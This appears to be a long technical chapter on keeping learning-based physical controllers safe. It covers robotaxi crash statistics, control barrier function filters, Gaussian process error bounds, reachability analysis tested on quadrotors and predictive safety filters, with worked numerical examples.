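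Rare situations are harder to deal with than updates. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before one of them killed someone. Few of those trips can have included a person wheeling a bicycle across the road at night, so they provided little evidence of how the software would respond to one. Waymo's 271 million miles likewise provide little evidence of how its cars handle construction closures on freeways.

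A fleet's mistakes are also less independent than those of human drivers. Three cars entered the same closure on Route 101, probably because they ran the same software and met the same arrangement of cones and signs. The 3/n rule assumes that failures are independent. When one unusual situation can mislead every car that meets it, a million miles on familiar streets provide far less evidence about how the cars will handle a new situation than the rule implies.

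A fleet's driving record can replace a safety proof for common kinds of harm on roads like those the fleet already uses, and its advantage there grows with every mile. It can't replace one for deaths, new types of road or hazards the cars have rarely encountered. A proof might help with some of these, but only if its assumptions covered them, and nobody has a model of everything that can happen on a street.

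For most other companies, the public lacks the data for this calculation. IIHS judged 50 crashes involving Cruise cars serious enough to report to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage. Cruise no longer holds either of its California permits for driverless cars, according to the California State Assembly. IIHS wants a national system that records miles as well as crashes, which would allow researchers to apply the same test to Tesla's robotaxis as to Waymo's.

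## Learning behind a safety filter: the pendulum and car-following experiments

A driving record accumulates only once a car is on the road, so it can't protect a machine that is still learning. Cheng and colleagues aimed to make the learning itself safe. They start from the first of the two claims behind this field, that real systems "would realistically fail or break" before trial and error found an optimal controller. They use a safety filter that checks every action the policy proposes and changes any that would take the system out of the safe set. Run-time assurance on the X-62A works in a similar way, but the agents that flew that aircraft had already trained in simulation, while this filter has to work from the first trial, when the policy has had almost no training.

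The method combines an RL policy, a rough model of the machine, and a control barrier function. A Gaussian process corrects the model, and a small optimization enforces the barrier function at every step.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and whose value may fall only at a limited rate. The condition is

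h(next) ≥ (1 − k) · h(now),

with k between 0 and 1. If h is zero or more now, the right-hand side is too, so h can't become negative at the next step or at any later one. The safe set is therefore forward invariant, provided that the machine always has an action that meets the condition. A small k slows the machine down long before it reaches the edge, while k = 1 would let it reach the edge in a single step.

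Suppose a vehicle sets its closing speed v, the speed at which it approaches the car in front, every 0.1 seconds. It has to stay at least 2 metres back, so h is the gap minus 2 metres. If k is 0.2, h may fall by at most 20% per step. At a gap of 5 metres, h is 3 metres, so it must be at least 2.4 metres after the next step. The gap may therefore shrink by 0.6 metres in 0.1 seconds, which allows a closing speed of up to 6 metres per second. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 10 metres per second to 6 and leaves a proposed speed of 5 unchanged.

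If the model's prediction of the gap can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres per step, the filter has to allow for the full error. That leaves only 0.4 metres, and the limit falls to 4 metres per second. The table gives the highest allowed closing speed at other gaps, in metres per second. A negative number means the vehicle has to back away.

| Gap | Exact model | Error up to 0.05 m | Error up to 0.2 m |
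|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 4 m | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 m | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 m | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 m | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

With the larger error, the controller can't bring the vehicle closer than 3 metres, although 2 would be safe. A better model would remove most of that extra metre.

### Correcting a rough model

Cheng and colleagues write the dynamics as

x(next) = f(x) + g(x) · u + d(x).

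Here f and g make up the engineers' model, which may be poor (it might ignore friction, for example). The unknown part d is whatever the model leaves out. After each step, the program gets one measurement of d at that state by subtracting the model's prediction from what the machine did.

A Gaussian process uses these measurements to predict d at other states, as it did with terrain height for the SafeMDP rover. Before learning, it treats the value of d at each state as a random number from a normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two states are correlated, and the correlation is usually stronger for nearby states.

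A single measurement is enough to show how this works. Let d have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before learning, let y be the measured value, and let the measurement noise have a variance of 0.01. If the kernel gives c for the relation between the measured state and a new one, the prediction at the new state has

mean = c·y / 1.01

variance = 1 − c² / 1.01.

For a nearby state with c = 0.9, the mean is 0.89y and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.44. For a distant state with c = 0.1, the mean is 0.10y and the standard deviation stays at almost 1. More measurements shrink the uncertainty around the states the machine has visited and leave it large elsewhere.

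The filter assumes that d lies within a set number of standard deviations of its mean. Two standard deviations give about 95% confidence. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so the program keeps only the latest thousand or so.

### The smallest safe correction

At every step, the filter looks for the smallest correction c to the proposed action that satisfies the barrier condition even at the bad end of the error bars. Here c is a change in the action, no longer the kernel's value. The filter solves

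minimize |c| + K·ε

subject to m − z·σ ≥ (1 − k) · h(now) − ε,

where m is the predicted value of h after the corrected action, σ is the uncertainty in that prediction, and z is the number of standard deviations. The corrected action must also stay within the limits of the actuators. Cheng and colleagues use only functions h that are linear in the state, so each limit is a flat boundary, and a computer can solve the problem quickly at each step.

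The slack term ε lets the filter fall short of the barrier condition when the motors or brakes are too weak to meet it. K sets the penalty for using slack and is very large, such as 10¹², so the filter uses slack only when it has to. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, in convex problems like this one, a large enough penalty of this kind gives exactly the same answer as a hard limit whenever the hard limit can be met.

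### Learning from the action the machine took

A filter can make the machine safe while the policy learns very little. Suppose the policy proposes 10 metres per second and the filter applies 6. The reward then results from driving at 6, so if the learning program looks for improvements around 10, it is searching among actions the vehicle will never take.

Cheng and colleagues therefore add the filter's earlier corrections to the policy's later proposals. In the example, the correction was −4, so the next version starts from 10 − 4 = 6 and explores around 6. The filter checks the new proposal and corrects it again if necessary. After many rounds, the proposal is the policy's own output plus the sum of all earlier corrections. Calculating that sum exactly would require storing every earlier version of the policy, so a second neural network learns to approximate the sum.

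Errors in this network do not make the machine less safe, because the filter still checks the final proposal. The filter also corrects less as training continues, because the proposals become safe without it.

### What the theorem promises

By the theorem, if the filter never needs slack, the safe set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the error bars are wrong. This holds whichever RL method trains the policy. If the model is exact, the probability is 1.

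If the filter needs slack, but never more than ε, the theorem promises that the machine will stay in a larger set. Adding ε/k to both sides of the relaxed condition gives

h(next) + ε/k ≥ (1 − k) · (h(now) + ε/k),

which is the original barrier condition for h + ε/k. The machine therefore keeps h at or above −ε/k. In the vehicle example, a shortfall of up to 0.1 metres per step could let the gap shrink to 1.5 metres. The shortfall must stay within that bound throughout the larger set as well.

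The theorem also limits how much the reward can drop from one version of the controller to the next, if the policy learns by trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a method that keeps each update small. The drop is at most

2λγ·Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount on later rewards, Δ limits how far the policy can change in one update, and λ measures how much a single action can alter the expected total. With γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the permitted drop is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. It also applies to the controller before the filter's latest correction, and Cheng and colleagues note that it may fail when a neural network imitates the earlier corrections. The safety promise is much the more useful half of the theorem.

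### The pendulum and the cars

Both experiments compared two standard RL methods, TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), with and without the filter. DDPG learns from stored experience.

In the first experiment, the policy had to keep a simulated pendulum upright by applying a torque of up to 15 units at its pivot. The pendulum was considered safe within 1 radian (about 57°) of upright. Its mass and length were both 1, but the filter's model used 1.4 for each. The effect of a torque is inversely proportional to the mass times the square of the length, so the model predicted 36% of the real effect.

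In the second experiment, five simulated cars followed one another along a straight road, and the policy controlled the acceleration of the fourth. The fourth car received the position, speed and acceleration of every other car wirelessly. The reward favoured saving fuel and keeping 3 metres from the cars in front and behind, while the filter enforced a hard limit of 2 metres. The fourth car's model of itself left out drag. According to the paper's appendix, Cheng and colleagues also made its model of the other drivers underestimate how strongly they corrected their speed, by 12.5%, and how strongly they reacted to a short gap, by 10%. Every car's acceleration included random noise.

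| | Pendulum | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods | Went far outside the safe set while learning | Collided in almost all trials, even late in training |
| The same methods with the filter | Never left the safe set | Never broke the 2-metre limit |

During the first trials with the filter, the pendulum went to the edge of the safe set and stayed there, because the policy kept pushing it outwards and the filter corrected the policy's actions only enough to keep the pendulum inside. By the end of training, the pendulum moved quickly to the upright position and the filter made no corrections.

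The filtered methods also learned the pendulum task faster and more reliably. In the car task, TRPO improved with the filter, but DDPG never found a good policy with or without it. The filtered version of DDPG still stayed safe throughout, which is the best evidence in the paper that safety did not depend on how well the policy learned.

### What the simulations can establish

Both experiments were simulated, so a collision between cars could do no damage, and the simulator kept running when the pendulum passed 57°. The results support the claim that standard RL methods cross safety limits many times while they learn, which is narrower than the paper's opening claim. Crossing those limits on a real machine might still do little damage, as with the small walking robots that survived their falls.

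The comparison also gave the filter a large advantage, since only the filter had a model of the machine. In the pendulum task, the reward did not include the 1-radian limit, so the standard methods could not learn that it existed. A comparison with a method that was penalized for crossing the limit would have been more informative.

The pendulum experiment doesn't quite fit the theorem either, because the theorem assumes that the model's error d depends only on the state. The error in the effect of gravity meets this assumption, since it depends only on the pendulum's angle. But the model was also wrong about the effect of torque, and that error grew with the torque. At full torque, the real acceleration from the motor was 45 radians per second squared, while the model predicted about 16. The filter can choose different torques in the same state, so a function of the state alone can't represent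 this error. The filter still kept the pendulum safe, but the proof doesn't explain why.

The car experiment also departs from the theorem, but in a different way. The theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, but the cars' acceleration included random noise.

### A safe set that weak brakes can't keep

The theorem requires every state in the safe set to have an action that meets the barrier condition. Cheng and colleagues assume such a set is given and acknowledge that computing one is difficult.

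The vehicle in the car-following experiment could change its speed instantly, but a real car needs time to brake. At a gap of 5 metres, the filter with an exact model allows a closing speed of 6 metres per second. After a tenth of a second at that speed, the gap is 4.4 metres and the closing speed limit is 4.8 metres per second. To meet that limit one step later, the car would have to decelerate at 12 metres per second squared. Uber's software in Tempe treated braking above 7 metres per second squared as an emergency. So "at least 2 metres behind the car in front" is not a valid safe set for a car with ordinary brakes. A valid one would have to account for speed, as the margin for separation between two aircraft does.

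The simulated cars may not have had this difficulty. The appendix to Cheng and colleagues' paper gives a range for acceleration of −100 to 100, without units. If these are metres per second squared, the cars could brake with about ten times the force of gravity. A car closing at 10 metres per second would then need half a metre to match the speed of the car in front. At 7 metres per second squared, it would need about 7 metres. Brakes that strong make it much easier for a filter to avoid using its slack, so the absence of violations is weak evidence that the filter would work in cars with ordinary brakes.

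The guarantee also covers only runs that begin inside the safe set, since a filter cannot prevent a violation that has already happened. This condition is easy to overlook even in simulation. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that Safe-Control-Gym, a set of simulated control tasks, silently replaces users' chosen starting ranges for its quadrotors. With the default ranges, about a third of the two-dimensional runs and two thirds of the three-dimensional ones start outside the angle limit.

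### Error bars for one state and for a whole run

A two-standard-deviation error bar has about a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen state. The theorem applies that probability to the whole run, in which the filter relies on a new error bar at every step.

Only errors towards the edge of the safe set are dangerous. At each step, there is about a 2.3% chance of such an error exceeding two standard deviations, so over 100 independent steps the chance of at least one would be about 90%. But the errors are correlated, because d usually has similar values at nearby states, and a single bad prediction may do no harm. In the vehicle example, if the error at a 5-metre gap is 0.3 metres instead of 0.2, h falls to 2.3 instead of 2.4, which is still far from zero. The true risk may therefore be small, but the stated probability doesn't bound it.

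One fix is to divide the permitted risk among the steps. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2018) do this for a series of N test trajectories in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*. If each trajectory has at most a δ/N chance of being unsafe, the chance that any of them is unsafe is at most δ, whether or not they are independent. Dividing a total risk of 5% among 1,000 steps in this way would require error bars of about four standard deviations. The method requires the engineer to set the number of steps in advance and the Gaussian process to describe the uncertainty correctly.

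Another repair is an error bound that holds at every state at once. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, prove one by covering the possible states with a grid of M points. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error everywhere is at most

√(2 · ln(M/δ)) standard deviations,

plus a small allowance for what happens between the grid points. For a state of two numbers, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, a grid with a spacing of one hundredth of each range has about 10,000 points. With δ = 5%, the error bars are then about five standard deviations wide. For a state of ten numbers, such as the positions and speeds of five cars, they are about ten.

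Setting the error bound at more standard deviations can make the filter much more cautious. If the 0.2-metre error in the vehicle example represents two standard deviations, then five would be 0.5 metres, and the speed limit at a 5-metre gap would fall from 4 metres per second to 1. With ten, the vehicle would have to back away. Collecting more data would shrink the standard deviation and relax these limits, but the vehicle needs to move to collect it.

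The bound also assumes that the real machine's unknown dynamics are a typical draw from the Gaussian process the engineer chose, and calculation can't verify this assumption. Lederer and colleagues observe that earlier uniform bounds depended on constants that were very hard to calculate, and that researchers typically replaced these constants with heuristic values that had no theoretical basis.

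The error bars matter most in the first trial. The program updates the Gaussian process only after that trial ends, so during it the filter depends entirely on the uncertainty the engineers assumed at the start. If they assumed too little, the machine could leave the safe set before it has learned anything.

### A filter that learns its own model

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a filter that needs no engineers' model. They had in mind machines such as the cooling systems of data centres, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits and the operators already have records of past behaviour. The filter doesn't predict the whole state. It predicts only the quantity that has a limit, which they call a safety signal, using

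s(next) ≈ s(now) + w(x) · u.

A small neural network takes the state x and outputs w, the sensitivity of the signal s to each part of the action. If the predicted signal would exceed its limit L, the filter changes the action to

u_safe = u − w · (s(now) + w·u − L) / (w·w).

This is the smallest change that brings the prediction back to the limit, and it takes only a few lines of code. The formula assumes the action would break at most one limit at a time.

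The filter acts only when the next step would cross the limit, which corresponds to k = 1 in the barrier condition. At a gap of 2.5 metres, it would let the vehicle from the earlier example close at 5 metres per second, whereas the barrier filter with an exact model and k = 0.2 would allow 1 metre per second. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle would arrive at exactly 2 metres and, unless it could stop instantly, break the limit on the following step. Dalal and colleagues dealt with this by moving the limit inwards, so that the filter began acting some distance before the real boundary.

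The filter was tested on four simulated tasks. In two, the policy moved a ball towards a target inside a box, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls. DDPG was trained ten times on each task, and with the filter it never crossed a boundary. Subtracting a penalty from the reward near the boundaries was also tried, but all six widths of the penalty zone resulted in many violations. In the spaceship tasks, only the filtered version learned to reach the target, since the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

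This comparison is fairer to standard RL than the pendulum experiment was, because the rewards did discourage unsafe behaviour. But the count of zero excludes the data used to train the filter. For each task, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, each ending when time ran out or the object crossed a boundary. On a real machine, each crossing could have been a crash. They argue that industrial plants already have a cautious backup controller that takes over near a limit, so operators could collect such data without harm. This argument is reasonable for a cooling system but much less so for a walking robot, which may have no safe backup.

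The learned model also has no error bars, so the filter can't allow for the model's errors and its safety isn't guaranteed. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal a bad filter. When the team collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate on average, but the filter worked less well. They conclude that the variety of the data mattered more than the accuracy of the fit. Cheng and colleagues make a much stronger argument for safety, but it requires an engineers' model and a valid safe set.

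### Barrier filters on real robots

Researchers have since tested barrier filters with RL policies on humanoids and robot arms. The policies in the following tests learned in simulation, so the tests are evidence about how filters work on hardware, but not about whether filters make learning on hardware safe.

Some teams use the filter only during training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) filtered the actions of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and subtracted reward whenever the filter intervened. They then ran the policy on a real G1 without the filter, because the robot's onboard computer is limited and its state estimates are noisy. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the barrier method failed to do.

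In a simpler simulated task, a point had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The table shows how removing the filter affected success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

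After the team removed the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one with no safety training. It had probably learned to rely on the filter's corrections, much as ToddlerBot came to depend on the robot arm that held it up. The reward penalty prevented this. It also accounts for nearly all of the safety that remained without the filter, since training with the penalty alone worked almost as well as training with both.

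Removing the filter also removes the guarantee. *HULK* (2026) trains a humanoid for heavy pushing and lifting in a similar way, and it states that the barrier function's guarantee does not carry over to the deployed policy. *CBF-RL*'s hardware results therefore show only how the robot performed in tests, as do those of the other humanoids.

Other teams leave the filter on, and *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a reason. When a humanoid policy was commanded to cross the robot's arms, the arms collided. Correcting the commanded pose beforehand did not always prevent a collision, because the policy could follow a safe command inaccurately.

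The most detailed measurements come from Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They first added a barrier filter to an existing policy for a Kinova robot arm. Starting from a posture the policy had not been trained on, the unfiltered arm exceeded a joint limit and triggered a safety shutdown, while the filtered arm stayed within its limits. In normal conditions, the filter did not measurably change the arm's movements.

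A walking policy then ran on a real Unitree H1 for about a minute with each controller. The policy had already trained with a method that discourages violations. The table gives the violations per second.

| Limit | Policy alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 |

Total violations fell by 92%, but almost all of the improvement was in torque, and capping the torque command would have achieved much the same. The filter had little effect on joint speed, and a second version raised the rate of speed violations to 1.32. In simulation, however, both versions removed every violation.

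Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the difference between simulation and hardware to errors in the model. The manufacturer's description misstated the robot's mass by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its weight, and the team could only partly correct the error. They prove that if the error in each joint's acceleration is at most e, the joint can exceed its speed limit by no more than about e/λ, where λ sets how quickly the filter lets the joint approach the limit. The ε/k in the pendulum paper comes from the same reasoning. The guarantee therefore keeps violations small rather than preventing them, and its usefulness depends on knowing e.

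In 200 simulated trials with a fast walking command, the unfiltered policy always ended up violating a joint or collision limit, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the robot violated no limits but fell over every time, after about 3 seconds. The safe set covered the joints but not balance. On uneven ground, the filter sometimes found no action that met all the limits, and the team had to fall back on damping the joints or on the policy with only its torque capped, neither of which has a guarantee.

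*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for situations in which no safe action exists. A neural network estimates the worst harm that would follow each action if the robot did its best to limit harm from then on. A second network makes the smallest change to the action that keeps this estimate within the limit. If no action can do that, it approximates the action with the least predicted harm. In simulation, a humanoid walking near a protected area stayed out of it in 99.95% of cases and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. After a hard push towards a person, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person.

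The team also demonstrated these policies on a real G1 but reports no failure rate for the hardware. Zhang and colleagues describe the learned estimate as practical rather than a formal certificate. Their filter does not need a model of the dynamics or a safe set computed in advance, the two hardest requirements of the 2019 method, but without them it has no proof of safety.

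## A quadrotor whose safety model can be wrong: guarantees tested in flight

The filter built by Cheng and colleagues needs engineers to supply a valid safe set and a reliable limit on the model's error. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) describe a filter that computes the safe set, learns the error limit from flight data, and checks during flight whether that limit still holds. They tested it on real quadrotors that were learning to control their altitude.

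The method grew out of earlier work at Stanford and Berkeley. Gillula (2013), in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, describes the original version, in which a quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved. The safety calculation assumed a fixed worst case. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, replaced that worst case with an estimate from flight data and periodically recomputed the safe set. Their quadrotor used RL on the real machine to learn an altitude controller that outperformed the team's hand-tuned one.

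### Computing the safe set

Fisac and colleagues model only vertical flight. The state is the height h and the vertical speed v, and the action u is the thrust, from 0 to 1:

dh/dt = v

dv/dt = k·u − 9.8 + c + d(h, v).

The team measured the constants k and c by running the motors with the drone on a scale. The disturbance d is whatever acceleration the model leaves out. The drone has to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

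Reachability analysis treats safety as a game. The controller chooses the thrust to keep the drone clear of the floor and ceiling, and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst disturbance within a stated bound. V(x) is the smallest clearance the drone will ever have, starting from state x, if both play perfectly. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more.

Near the floor, a simplified version needs only school physics. Suppose full thrust can accelerate the drone upwards at 6 metres per second squared and the disturbance can take away at most 1.5. In the worst case, the drone slows its fall at 4.5 metres per second squared. If it is falling at speed v from height h,

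V = h − v² / (2 · 4.5).

At 3 metres per second, the quadrotor needs 1 metre to stop. At a height of 2 metres, V is therefore 1. At 0.9 metres, V is −0.1, so a crash can't be ruled out.

Most machines have no such formula. A computer instead lays a grid over the possible states, sets V at each point to the present clearance ℓ(x), and repeatedly updates it:

V(x) ← min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }.

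When the values stop changing, the points with V ≥ 0 approximate the largest set of states that the machine can keep safe under the assumed bound. In flight, the computer only has to look up V. The learner may do anything while V is positive, but when V falls to zero, a safe policy takes over and chooses the action that raises V most against the worst disturbance. Fisac and colleagues prefer this strongest correction because it leaves some room for error, though a smaller one would be enough if the model were right.

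### Learning the bound from flight data

The bound on the disturbance determines the size of the safe set. In the example, if the disturbance could reduce the drone's deceleration by up to 4 metres per second squared, the drone would need 2.25 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. At 6, it couldn't stop a fall, and the safe set would be empty. A bound that is too small is dangerous. If the bound is 1.5 but the real disturbance is 3, a drone falling at 3 metres per second will still hit the floor at about 1.7 metres per second when the safe policy takes over at a height of 1 metre.

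The program learns the bound by fitting a Gaussian process to the model's errors, as Cheng and colleagues' program does, and taking the 95% interval at every grid point. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues introduced this step in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* because Gillula and Tomlin's method had no principled way to handle noise, outliers or states the drone had not visited. Here too, the 95% applies to each state, not to a whole flight.

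### Checking the bound in the air

The safety proof only needs the disturbance bound to be right at all the states that share one value of V, which can be any value between zero and the drone's present V. V changes continuously as the drone moves, so a drone at V = 0.5 can't reach the floor without passing through V = 0.3. If the real disturbance is within the bound at every state where V is exactly 0.3, the safe policy can stop V from falling any further there, and the drone would still be safe even if the model were wrong at every other state.

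Ideally, the program would calculate the probability that at least one of these contours is right. But that requires the joint probability of many uncertain values, and the available methods could handle only about 25 at a time. In the flights, the team instead checked only the current state. At each moment, the program calculated the probability λ that the disturbance was within the bound, given all measurements so far. If λ fell below a threshold, the safe policy took over until λ recovered.

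For example, suppose the program calculated the bound from an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a range of ±0.98. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, λ falls from 95% to 64%. With a threshold of 80%, the safe policy would take control even though the drone was still well inside the safe set.

This check gives a weaker guarantee than the full calculation. With probability at least λ, the safe policy keeps V from falling at that moment. Whether the drone stays safe afterwards depends on the states it goes through.

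Akametalu and colleagues confined the drone to a smaller set when a measured disturbance was at least 90% of the way from the centre of the bound to its edge (0.9 for a bound of ±1). The program raised the minimum permitted V from zero to the drone's current value, and the drone had to stay in the smaller set until the program had learned a new bound. Fisac and colleagues dropped this lasting restriction, so the learner can get control back sooner.

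### From free fall to flight

In the first flight that Fisac and colleagues report, the drone never crashed, although the learner began in mid-air with all its parameters at zero. At first it commanded no useful thrust, so the drone fell. At the edge of the safe set, the safe policy applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the ground. Control then switched between the learner and the safe policy for some time. After about 40 seconds, the learner managed to climb towards its target, and after about 60 it was roughly following a course that alternated between 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres above the floor.

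The safe policy also slowed learning, because the learner could learn little about its own commands while the safe policy was flying. Akametalu and colleagues had reduced this problem on a simulated cart and pole by adding a penalty that rises steeply near the edge of the safe set. The learner then kept away from the edge, needed fewer interventions and learned the task faster.

This flight is good evidence that a machine can learn from an almost useless starting policy without breaking. But the learner tuned only a simple altitude controller, while another controller kept the drone level and cameras around the room measured its position. The safe set came from a fixed, cautious bound of ±1.5 metres per second squared, so this flight tested neither the learned bound nor the check.

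A second flight tested both. The drone began with the same cautious bound, collected data for 10 seconds, and spent about 2 more seconds calculating a new bound and safe set. The new set was too large because it was based on so little data. Soon afterwards, the measured disturbance repeatedly approached the edge of the bound, and the check kept the drone away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the program calculated a third set, between the first two in size. After that, the check didn't intervene again.

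### Turning on a fan

For the last test, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter drone that wind disturbs more easily. Its bound stayed fixed at ±2 metres per second squared, which was ample in still air. The drone followed a slow up-and-down course, and after about 45 seconds the team switched on a fan. The fan stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so the airflow was strongest near the ground. Keeping the drone level against the wind used up some of the motors' power and disturbed its vertical motion.

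Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, although it still had its computed safe set and safe policy. With the check, the program detected the mismatch during the descent and kept the drone out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

Akametalu and colleagues had obtained a similar result by giving a drone a bound ten times too small. The drone hit the ground twice in a row without the check, but with it the drone kept retreating until it reached the state the program had calculated to be safest, and stayed there until a new bound was ready. The first measurements were already outside the bound, so the proof's conditions did not hold, but the drone stayed safe.

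The theory also doesn't cover the fan test. Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance depends only on the drone's state, but a fan that starts halfway through a flight changes the disturbance at the same height and speed. They suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process when conditions change slowly, but the fan starts suddenly. The test shows that the check can work where the proof doesn't apply, but the paper reports only one flight with the check and one without, too few to show how reliably it works.

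The arrangement of the fan also helped, because the wind grew stronger towards the floor. The drone met weaker wind before it reached dangerous wind, and it had calmer air above it. A sudden downdraught just above the floor might have left too little time to react, and the check would not have helped if the wind had been too strong at every height.

### The cost of the grid

The vertical model's state has only two numbers. The table shows how much memory a grid with 100 points per dimension would need for larger states if each point stored one eight-byte value.

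| Numbers in the state | Grid points | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes |

The state in a full quadrotor model has twelve numbers. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that a robot arm needs at least two per joint, for position and speed, and that searching over possible actions multiplies the work again. Computing time is as much of an obstacle as storage. If the 2-second update in flight used 100 points per dimension, and computing time grew in proportion to the total number of points, an update for a six-number state would take more than six years.

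*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) got around this limit in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* by splitting a ten-dimensional quadrotor model into smaller parts and starting each update from the previous answer. Splitting works only if the parts affect one another weakly enough. The DeepReach method trains a neural network to approximate V without a grid, but the approximation can be wrong at states nobody has checked.

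### Planning a way out at every step

A predictive safety filter doesn't compute the whole safe set. At each step, it only looks for one safe way out of the machine's present situation. As Schoellig and colleagues describe it, the filter solves

minimize |u(0) − u_proposed|²

subject to x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) for the next T steps, with every state and action within its limits and x(T) in S.

Here S is a small set of states in which a simple controller is known to keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a car on an empty test track, S could be the states in which the car is standing still. The filter then lets the policy accelerate only if the car could still brake to a stop afterwards without hitting anything. The car rarely has to carry out this braking plan, because the filter makes a new one at the next step.

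If the model is exact, a machine that starts with a safe plan will always have one. After it takes the first action, the rest of the plan is still valid, and the simple controller can extend it by one step inside S. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables and four motors, a 50-step plan contains 800 numbers, compared with 10²⁴ grid points.

The guarantee requires a safe plan at the start, an accurate measurement of the state and a valid set S. Engineers can allow for a bounded model error by tightening the limits along the plan. If the predicted position can drift by 1 centimetre per step without correction, the margin has to reach 50 centimetres by the end of a 50-step plan. The filter also has to solve the problem before the next action is due. This can be difficult for nonlinear machines, and the solver may miss a plan that exists.

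*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids the optimization by simulating a fixed backup policy, much as the monitor on the X-62A simulates a level turn. The learned policy may act only if the backup could still bring the machine to a safe resting state afterwards. The backup can itself include a learned policy, which needs no separate proof because the simulation checks it at every step.

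Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping its pole within about 9° of upright. The learned policy had trained on 200-step runs. In 1,000-step runs, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known exactly, are free of random disturbances and are polynomial. The cart's dynamics are not polynomial, so he used a close approximation and acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly hold in such cases. He ran no hardware tests.

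### Safe sets learned by a neural network

A predictive filter with a very small set S makes a machine slow. For example, a robot arm that has to be able to stop within half a second must always move slowly enough to brake in that time. A larger S would let the machine move faster, but for most robots engineers can only approximate one, often with a neural network.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) explains why an approximate set can invalidate the proof even if every state in it is safe. In the earlier example, a drone 2 metres up and falling at 3 metres per second is safe. But a set containing only that state is useless as S, because the drone leaves it a moment later and the set gives no information about the states that follow.

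The paper proves that weaker conditions are sufficient. In some of its methods, the robot may leave the set as long as it can return within a fixed number of steps, and the planner requires the predicted path to pass through the set at a chosen step rather than only at the end. If the planner finds no new plan, an emergency procedure can still keep the robot safe, provided that the learned set lies inside a suitable invariant set. The paper also corrects a mistake in the team's earlier theory about which property the set needed.

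Researchers can still only estimate whether a particular network's set meets the weaker conditions. Lunardi and colleagues expect such sets to be easier to certify, and their tests support this, but they say they have not thoroughly validated it. In simulations of a six-joint arm, their methods broke fewer limits than existing ones. They also ran one method on a real arm, which showed that it is fast enough for hardware but did not establish that the guarantee holds there.

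### Safety from camera images

All these methods depend on knowing the machine's state. A motion-capture system provided it in the quadrotor flights, but a robot folding cloth has no short list of positions and speeds to measure.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) starts from camera images instead. One neural network compresses each image into a list of numbers, and another predicts how an action will change the list. A third detects whether a list represents a forbidden situation, such as a robot joint beyond its permitted angle. The planner then looks for actions that avoid forbidden situations even if the predictions are off by as much as the expected error.

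They set the size of that error with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no model of how the errors arise. The team sets aside n recorded steps that the networks did not train on, measures the prediction error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To keep the total risk below δ over T steps, the bound is the error in position

(n + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up.

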